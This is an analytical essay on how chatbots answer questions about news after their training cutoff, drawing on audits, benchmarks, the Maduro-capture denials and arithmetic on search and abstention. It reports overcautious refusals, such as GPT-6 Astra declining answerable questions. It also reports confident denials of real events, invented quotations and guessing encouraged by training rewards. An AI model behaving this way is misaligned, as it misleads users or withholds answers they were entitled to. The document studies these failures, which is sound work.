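### Fewer refusals on the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Some of its questions are neutral, some assume the claim is true, and some are meant to get the chatbot to spread it. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots declined 31 per cent of the questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. The share of answers repeating the false claim rose from 18 to 35 per cent.

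Correct answers rose too. A press release from NewsGuard (2025) counts refusals and false answers together as failures, and by that measure the failure rate fell from 49 to 35 per cent. The chatbots therefore corrected the false claim 65 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent. Whether this was an improvement depends on the cost of an error:

score in 2024 = 51 − 18L

score in 2025 = 65 − 35L

The two are equal when L is about 0.82. If repeating a false claim does as much harm as correcting one does good, the chatbots got slightly worse.

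Rewarded guessing may have contributed to the change, but the audits can't show how much. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that companies had trained most chatbots in 2024 to decline most questions about news and politics, so some of the earlier refusals reflected caution about the subject rather than a lack of information. The companies then relaxed this policy and added web search at around the same time. NewsGuard blames search for many of the new errors, because chatbots repeated false claims they found on unreliable sites rather than inventing them.

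The rates also vary a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a failure rate of 40 per cent for June 2025 and 25 per cent for July. In July, the chatbots repeated false claims only 20 per cent of the time. Comparing one August with the next could therefore exaggerate the trend.

More recent results are somewhat better. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026 and reports a false-answer rate of just over 28 per cent. In July, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots corrected the false claims about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). That test left out the questions designed to get around safeguards, so its result isn't directly comparable with the audits.

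Every claim in these tests is false, so a model that denied all recent news would get full marks. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that search a set of documents, avoids this problem by separating denials from abstentions. It counts a denial as wrong if the thing asked about exists and the documents cover it.

### Models that decline too much

Recent models can also make the opposite mistake, declining when they should answer. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asked five models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about financial news from January to September 2026. In one version the model had to choose one of four answers, and in the other it could also reply "IDK", for "I don't know". The last column, calculated from the paper's results, shows how large the penalty per error had to be before a model scored better with the option to decline.

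| Model | Correct when forced | Declined when allowed | Correct when allowed to decline | Wrong when allowed to decline | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 18.9% | 17.4% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 9.8% | 7.3% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0.46 |

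GPT-6 Astra was almost never wrong when it could decline, but declining would cut its score on an ordinary benchmark from 53.8 to 3.5 per cent. If a full point were deducted for each error, the other four models would score higher by declining, but Astra would still score higher by guessing.

It also seems to have declined many questions that it could have answered correctly. Its score of 53.8 per cent implies that it could answer about 38 per cent of the questions, if it picked at random from the four options on the rest. When allowed to decline, it answered fewer than 4 per cent. Li and colleagues found that its financial knowledge extended to about June 2026, so much of the test fell within that period. GPT-5 was similarly overcautious in FinDendro. The prompt may have contributed, since it instructed models to decline if "the available information" was insufficient, and a model could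 interpret this as only the text in the prompt.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, the rate at which models declined to answer ranged from 0 to 63 per cent, with Astra again the most cautious. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the rate by only about 5 percentage points on average, when it should have made the models decline far more often. The rate depended much more on the model than on whether there was a correct answer to choose.

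### What an error costs a real user

A model that abstains too often is useless, and many users would rather have a best guess than nothing. Someone who asks who probably won in Port Ellery may be satisfied with "Ruiz", while a reporter about to publish the result needs to know that the model has no record of it. A single penalty for wrong answers can't suit both. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an invented acronym expansion, which usually does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift.

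Real users also rarely say how bad a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary benchmarks have an advantage here, because their questions don't state a penalty either. A model that follows stated penalties perfectly would still have to work out from the conversation how bad an error would be.

A model can often avoid choosing between guessing and declining. The reply "Ruiz was the favourite, but my information ends in June" gives the user a best guess and makes clear that it is a forecast. If answers can only be scored as correct, wrong or abstaining, there is no obvious place for such a reply. Kalai and colleagues describe their three categories as deliberately simple and would like benchmarks to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

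Developers' published guidelines favour admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues describe OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, as ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. In OpenAI's announcement of their work, they add that, under the Spec, expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Anthropic was less specific when NPR asked about its test. A spokesperson said the company designs Claude to provide accurate and reliable information and to note when claims are disputed, which leaves open when it should decline to answer.

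OpenAI's ranking implies only that the penalty L is greater than zero. Penalties of 0.01 and 99 both fit the ranking, but a model would answer whenever it had more than about a 1 per cent chance of being right under the first, and only when it had more than a 99 per cent chance under the second.

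## Telling a coverage gap from an incentive failure

A fabrication about a later event needs both a missing fact and a decision to answer. A critic could therefore object that the distinction between a coverage gap and an incentive failure collapses, because every invented report would be an example of both. For a single error, the objection is largely right. The rate of errors is a product:

error rate = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are wrong

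If a model never lacked the fact, or never guessed when it did, it would make no such errors. The blame for an invented election result therefore can't be divided by percentage between the missing fact and the guess, just as a field's area can't be divided between its width and its length.

We can still ask what would have prevented the error. Giving the model the missing fact would affect the rest of its behavior differently from giving it a reason to decline to answer.

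### Changing one condition at a time

Suppose a model with a June 2026 cutoff reports that Petra Holm won the October election in Port Ellery. To test for a coverage gap, we ask again and include the local paper's report that Tomas Lind won. If the model now names Lind, the error depended on the missing fact. To test for an incentive failure, we remove the report, allow the model to reply "I don't know" and reward it for doing so. If it now declines to name a winner, the error also depended on the pressure to answer.

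Sampling is random, so we would have to run each version many times and compare the error rates. We should also run a version that replaces the newspaper report with an irrelevant article of the same length, in case a longer prompt alone changes the model's behaviour.

It is much easier to test whether a model can abstain when permitted than whether its training rewarded guessing. A line in the prompt can permit abstention or state a penalty for errors, and a model that then declines was evidently able to do so, though this doesn't explain why it answered by default. If the model still answers, the result is ambiguous, since it may be unable to tell that it lacks the fact, or its habit of answering may be too strong for one line of text to change. The incentive explanation is about training, so the best test of it would be to train two copies of the model with different rewards.

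*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) came close to this design. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered the same 1,000 factual questions with different sets of five passages. In one set, every passage came from a source that answered the question. In another, all five passages were on related subjects, but none contained the answer. The models had to use only the passages and label each reply as an answer or an abstention.

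When the passages lacked the answer and the prompt told the models to abstain if they had too little information, the models answered at most 3 per cent of the questions. Having to choose between answering and abstaining may explain much of this, because Llama 3.1 8B rarely answered even without that instruction. Supplying the fact was less effective. With good passages and no advice about abstaining, 56.9 per cent of the models' answers exactly matched the reference answer, although this measure also rejects some correct answers that are worded differently.

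Setiawan also planted errors in the passages it gave the models. One question asks who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", and a passage about the singer Tami Lynn answers it. Setiawan changed her name in the passage to Anne Archer and placed it among four passages that didn't contain an answer. Even with permission to abstain, the models answered 41.6 per cent of such questions, and 63 per cent of those answers repeated the planted error. Few of these were guesses, because the models had a text that answered the question and nothing in it showed that the answer was wrong. A false source is therefore a separate cause of error, and permission to abstain does little to prevent it.

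### Four combinations

A model either has a fact or lacks it, and either answers or declines, so a question about the Port Ellery election can get four kinds of reply.

| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| It has the fact | "Tomas Lind won", from a report in the prompt | "I don't know who won", despite the report |
| It lacks the fact | "Petra Holm won with 54 per cent" | "My information ends in June, so I can't say" |

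Only Holm's invented victory involves both a coverage gap and a possible incentive failure. The model that replies "My information ends in June" has the same gap but makes no error.

A model makes a different mistake when it disclaims knowledge of a fact it has learned. GPT-5 did this with an Intel share price that it could pick correctly from four options. More facts would not help here, and a larger reward for abstaining would probably make the problem worse.

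A model can also answer wrongly when it has the fact. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the accompanying text contained enough information for a plausible answer. The best models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Smaller models often went wrong even with sufficient text, so supplying the fact is not enough to fix those errors.

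Joren and colleagues also found that the best models answered correctly 35 to 62 per cent of the time when the text was insufficient. A fact missing from the text may still be in the weights, or the text may narrow the possibilities enough for a good guess. Insufficient text therefore doesn't always mean a coverage gap, though it does for an event after the cutoff that the text doesn't report.

The same distinction applies to each detail in a report. A search might find who won in Port Ellery but not the vote share. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small study, examines such partly covered questions. It found that once the prompt told models to stay within the supplied material, the main remaining failure was an answer that got the covered parts right and added an unsupported claim. A reader would find that claim hard to notice because most of the answer does come from the source.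 Whether the study found a difference between two models could also depend on which model graded the answers.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

The United States attacked Venezuela early on Saturday, 3 January 2026, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) reported this for the Associated Press in a story time-stamped 8:35 a.m. Eastern time that day.

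Hours after the raid, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media might have caused the confusion. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, said the question's premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that Maduro was still president as of late 2025.

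In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Barrett had consulted, reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. Neither model could have had the capture in its weights a few hours after it happened, so both must have got the news from a search or another source of current text.

*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model knows nothing from after its training cutoff. The cutoff was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Barrett used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). When the centre put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the centre blamed inconsistent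 decisions about when to search. It argued that if a company advertises live search, its chatbot's failure to use it on a plain question about current events is a product defect.

The retest accidentally tested the effect of supplying the missing fact. The weights were probably the same, but the news was now in the context window, and the error disappeared. As *Wired* implied, the model probably wouldn't have denied the event if it had been given the fact. But the cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because search could have supplied the fact on 3 January as well.

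It was not a controlled experiment, though. The problem seemed fixed within a couple of hours, and Marcus thought OpenAI had patched it, but random sampling could also have changed whether the model searched. It would have been better to ask the question twenty times within an hour, with search switched off for half of them.

Neither explanation accounts for the wording of the denial. Without searching, ChatGPT could have replied that its information ended in September 2024 and that it had no record of a capture. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would do so if the prompt offered that option. One possible cause of the flat denial is that guessing was rewarded. Another is training to correct false premises, which helps when someone asks about a hoax and scores well in audits like NewsGuard's.

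Only a current search could justify Perplexity's statement that no credible reporting supported the claim, because that is a statement about what has been published. CJR calls the reply technically accurate because it was dated "as of late 2025". This seems too generous, as the date applied only to Maduro being president, not to the statement that there had been no invasion.

ChatGPT had made a similar denial in July 2024. Five hours after a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, it described rumours of an assassination attempt as misinformation, according to Futurism's *Newsflash, Buddy*, which summarised a *Washington Post* investigation.

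### Deciding when to search

Searching takes time and money, so most chatbots don't do it for every question. CJR explains that automated systems decide when to search, using signals from the prompt and its context, and that companies don't disclose how. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question about Maduro as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore used less computing power on it and may have relied on old data.

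It is hard for a frozen model to decide from its weights alone whether to search. A search is most useful when something has changed since the cutoff, but the weights hold no trace of such a change. Maduro was a familiar name and had long been president, so the model may have treated the question as one it could already answer. It would be safer to base the decision on the kind of question than on the model's confidence. An officeholder can change any day, so a system could search whenever someone asks who holds an office.

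### How much a missing record proves

ChatGPT had no record of Maduro's capture, and its reply treated this as evidence that there had been none. Bayes' rule shows when that is reasonable:

odds that it happened, given no record = prior odds × P(no record, if it happened) / P(no record, if it did not)

If we ignore false reports, an event that never happened leaves no record, so the bottom of the fraction, the chance of finding no record if the event didn't happen, is 1. The top, the chance of finding no record if it did happen, depends on when the event would have taken place. Suppose a user asks whether a government minister resigned, and that a model should put the probability at 50% before consulting its weights. The chances of finding no record are invented for illustration.

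| When the resignation would have happened | Chance of no record if it did | Chance that it did, given no record |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the cutoff | 1% | 1% |
| In the last month before the cutoff | 50% | 33% |
| After the cutoff | 100% | 50% |

If a model has no record of a supposed older event, that is strong evidence that the event didn't happen. A missing record is not evidence about an event after the cutoff, because the model would have no record of it either way. It should therefore leave the answer as uncertain as it was before.

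The capture of a president by a foreign army is much less likely than a resignation. If a model gave it a prior chance of 1 in 1,000, "I have no record of this and it would be very surprising" would be a reasonable reply. But the question is also evidence that the capture happened. If people are 100 times as likely to ask about a capture that happened as about one that didn't, the chance rises to about 9 per cent, and if they are 1,000 times as likely, it rises to 50 per cent. The true ratio is hard to know because rumours and hoaxes also prompt questions, but neither probability is low enough to justify replying "That didn't happen".

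Events from the last months before the cutoff are hard to classify because a model may have read only one or two reports about them and retained very little. Whether it has a coverage gap can then depend on how we ask. It may fail to name a minister but pick the right name from a list of four more often than chance, which shows that its weights hold some information. A model is especially prone to deny that such an event happened, because the date falls before its stated cutoff and its training data appears to cover it.

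The weight of an empty search result likewise depends on how likely the search was to find a report if the event had happened. A few hours after the raid on Venezuela, a working news search would almost certainly have found reports of it, so an empty result would have been good evidence that there had been no raid. But a search for the Port Ellery result might well find nothing even if the town had voted. The reply "I searched and found no report of an election" would be true whether or not the town had voted, and it would be more useful if it included where the system had searched.

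A page that explicitly leaves the question open is better than no page. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found that models abstained more appropriately when the search results included such negative evidence. For instance, a model that finds a notice that the count in Port Ellery will finish on Friday can report that instead of naming a winner.

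### What search fixes

Search addresses the coverage gap by putting the missing fact in the context window. Xie and colleagues measured its effect on nine models with 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. Some unanswerable questions were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, while others had a false premise or lacked a necessary detail. For each question, the models could search an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times.

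With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, while the abstention rate on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. Much of this fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose abstention rate dropped from about 61 to 28 per cent. The other eight models' rates fell by an average of only about 2.5 percentage points.

Those eight models declined to answer about 63 per cent of questions whose answers nobody knows, the type closest to later news, with or without search. Their accuracy on comparable answerable questions rose from about 44 to 62 per cent with search. Search therefore filled many gaps but left the models just as likely to answer when there was nothing to find. More searching may even increase guessing. When o4-mini could search more times, its accuracy levelled off at about seven searches, but it kept becoming less likely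 to decline when it should have.

The errors that remain in real products have several causes. One of the largest studies of these errors is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions, and journalists judged 2,709 answers.

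They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common kind was poor sourcing, such as citing a page that did not support the claim, which affected 31 per cent. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20 per cent. In a larger set of 3,113 questions, which included some on local news, the assistants refused to answer only 17.

The low refusal rate doesn't by itself show an incentive failure, because a good search would have answered many of the questions. One example is "Who is the Pope?" Pope Francis had died in April, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in at least one test. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply, so it had the information it needed and failed to use it.

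Other answers went wrong in ways that call for different remedies:

- Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006, so the system needed to check the date of the page.
- Asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity cited BBC articles but gave two quotations that appeared in none of them and altered a third. Another search would not help much if the model adds to what it finds.
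- Gemini denied that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days. They had launched in June 2024, a year before the question, so a recent cutoff may not explain this denial.

The study can't show how common each cause is because it judged finished answers and did not repeat the questions while supplying the facts or allowing the assistants to abstain. It also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which may have caused some of the sourcing problems.

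In the BBC's own tests, the share of assistants' answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent six months later, although the first round used mostly paid versions and the second used free ones. The models have changed a great deal since then, but the EBU does not seem to have repeated the full study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures in July 2026. More recent audits suggest that some problems no longer involve factual errors. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but lent support to conspiracy theories because they failed on context and judgement.

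Rejecting search results that conflict with what a model learned in training is a risky way to catch false sources. Setiawan had each model answer a second time without any passages and abstain if its two answers conflicted. The share of misleading questions answered fell from 41.6 to 13.3 per cent, but the check also discarded many correct answers. It would probably do worse on news from after the training cutoff. If a model's training data names Ana Ruiz as mayor and a search finds a report that Tomas Lind has since won, the conflict would trigger the check even though the report is true and the training data is out of date.

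### What a date or retraining can change

Putting today's date in the prompt can help a model infer that "the latest election" may be missing from its training data. The date doesn't supply the result, so its best use is probably to prompt the model to search or abstain.

No one seems to have measured how giving a model the date affects invented news, and related experiments are not very encouraging. OLMo 2 could repeat the year it was given but seldom chose verb tenses to match, and telling Llama 3 8B its cutoff made it reject more true news as well as more false news. A model that hasn't learned what to conclude from the date could therefore switch from inventing news to denying it in some cases.

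Retraining closes gaps more thoroughly, because it puts the facts into the weights, where the model can use them without a search. Models' news scores fall sharply at their cutoffs, which gives a rough idea of the effect, although the questions before and after a cutoff differ. GPT-4 offers a closer comparison, because its accuracy on the same 2022 events rose considerably once its training data covered them.

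But a retrained model has a new cutoff and immediately starts to fall behind. Models are usually released four or five months after their cutoff, so retraining could not have helped anyone who asked about Maduro on the morning of his capture. Retraining also doesn't change the model's habit of guessing unless the developer changes the rewards too.

### Why training to abstain adds no facts

Training a model to abstain replaces wrong answers with admissions of ignorance, but it can't make those answers correct because it doesn't supply the missing information. If a model guesses among m equally likely outcomes and answers a share q of the questions, it gets q / m of all questions right, so answering less often reduces its correct answers as well as its errors. With ten equally likely candidates for mayor, a model that always answers is right 10 per cent of the time and wrong 90 per cent. If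 it answers only one question in ten, it is right 1 per cent of the time and wrong 9 per cent.

The model also has to decline the right questions. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several kinds of refusal training on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The table shows the results when the model was given no supporting text, with the published rates converted into percentages of all questions.

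| Version of the model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 57 | 3 |
| Trained with R-tuning | 32 | 49 | 19 |
| Trained with one version of a method called ICFT | 40 | 49 | 10 |

R-tuning removed about 8 points of wrong answers but also 8 points of correct ones, so it would raise the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were about as large as the credit for a correct one. One version of ICFT removed the same share of wrong answers and lost almost no correct ones. Two other versions never abstained, so success depended heavily on the details of the training. Those two got about 44 per cent of the questions right, a gain that abstention can't explain. Joren and colleagues saw a loss like R-tuning's in a Mistral model, which abstained more after further training but gave fewer correct answers.

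### Using search and abstention together

A hypothetical example shows how search and abstention training combine. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about events after a model's cutoff. When the model lacks the fact, it guesses 90 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of those guesses are right. Search finds the answers to 800 of the questions, and the model always reports those answers correctly. Abstention training reduces how often the model guesses when it lacks the fact from 90 to 10 per cent.

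| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 45 | 855 | 100 |
| Search only | 809 | 171 | 20 |
| Abstention training only | 5 | 95 | 900 |
| Both | 801 | 19 | 180 |

Abstention training alone gives fewer wrong answers than search alone, but it leaves users with almost no news. Search alone gives them most of the news, but also 171 errors that look like correct answers. Because the error rate is a product, the reductions multiply. Search cuts the number of wrong answers by a factor of 5, abstention training by a factor of 9, and the two together by a factor of 45.

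Real systems will gain less than this if the remedies interfere with each other. In tests by Xie and colleagues, search made some models more likely to answer unanswerable questions. If search doubled the rate of guessing on the 200 questions for which it found nothing, wrong answers with both remedies would rise from 19 to 38. A developer who adds search to a model trained to abstain should therefore measure again how often it abstains with search on, including on questions for which search finds nothing.
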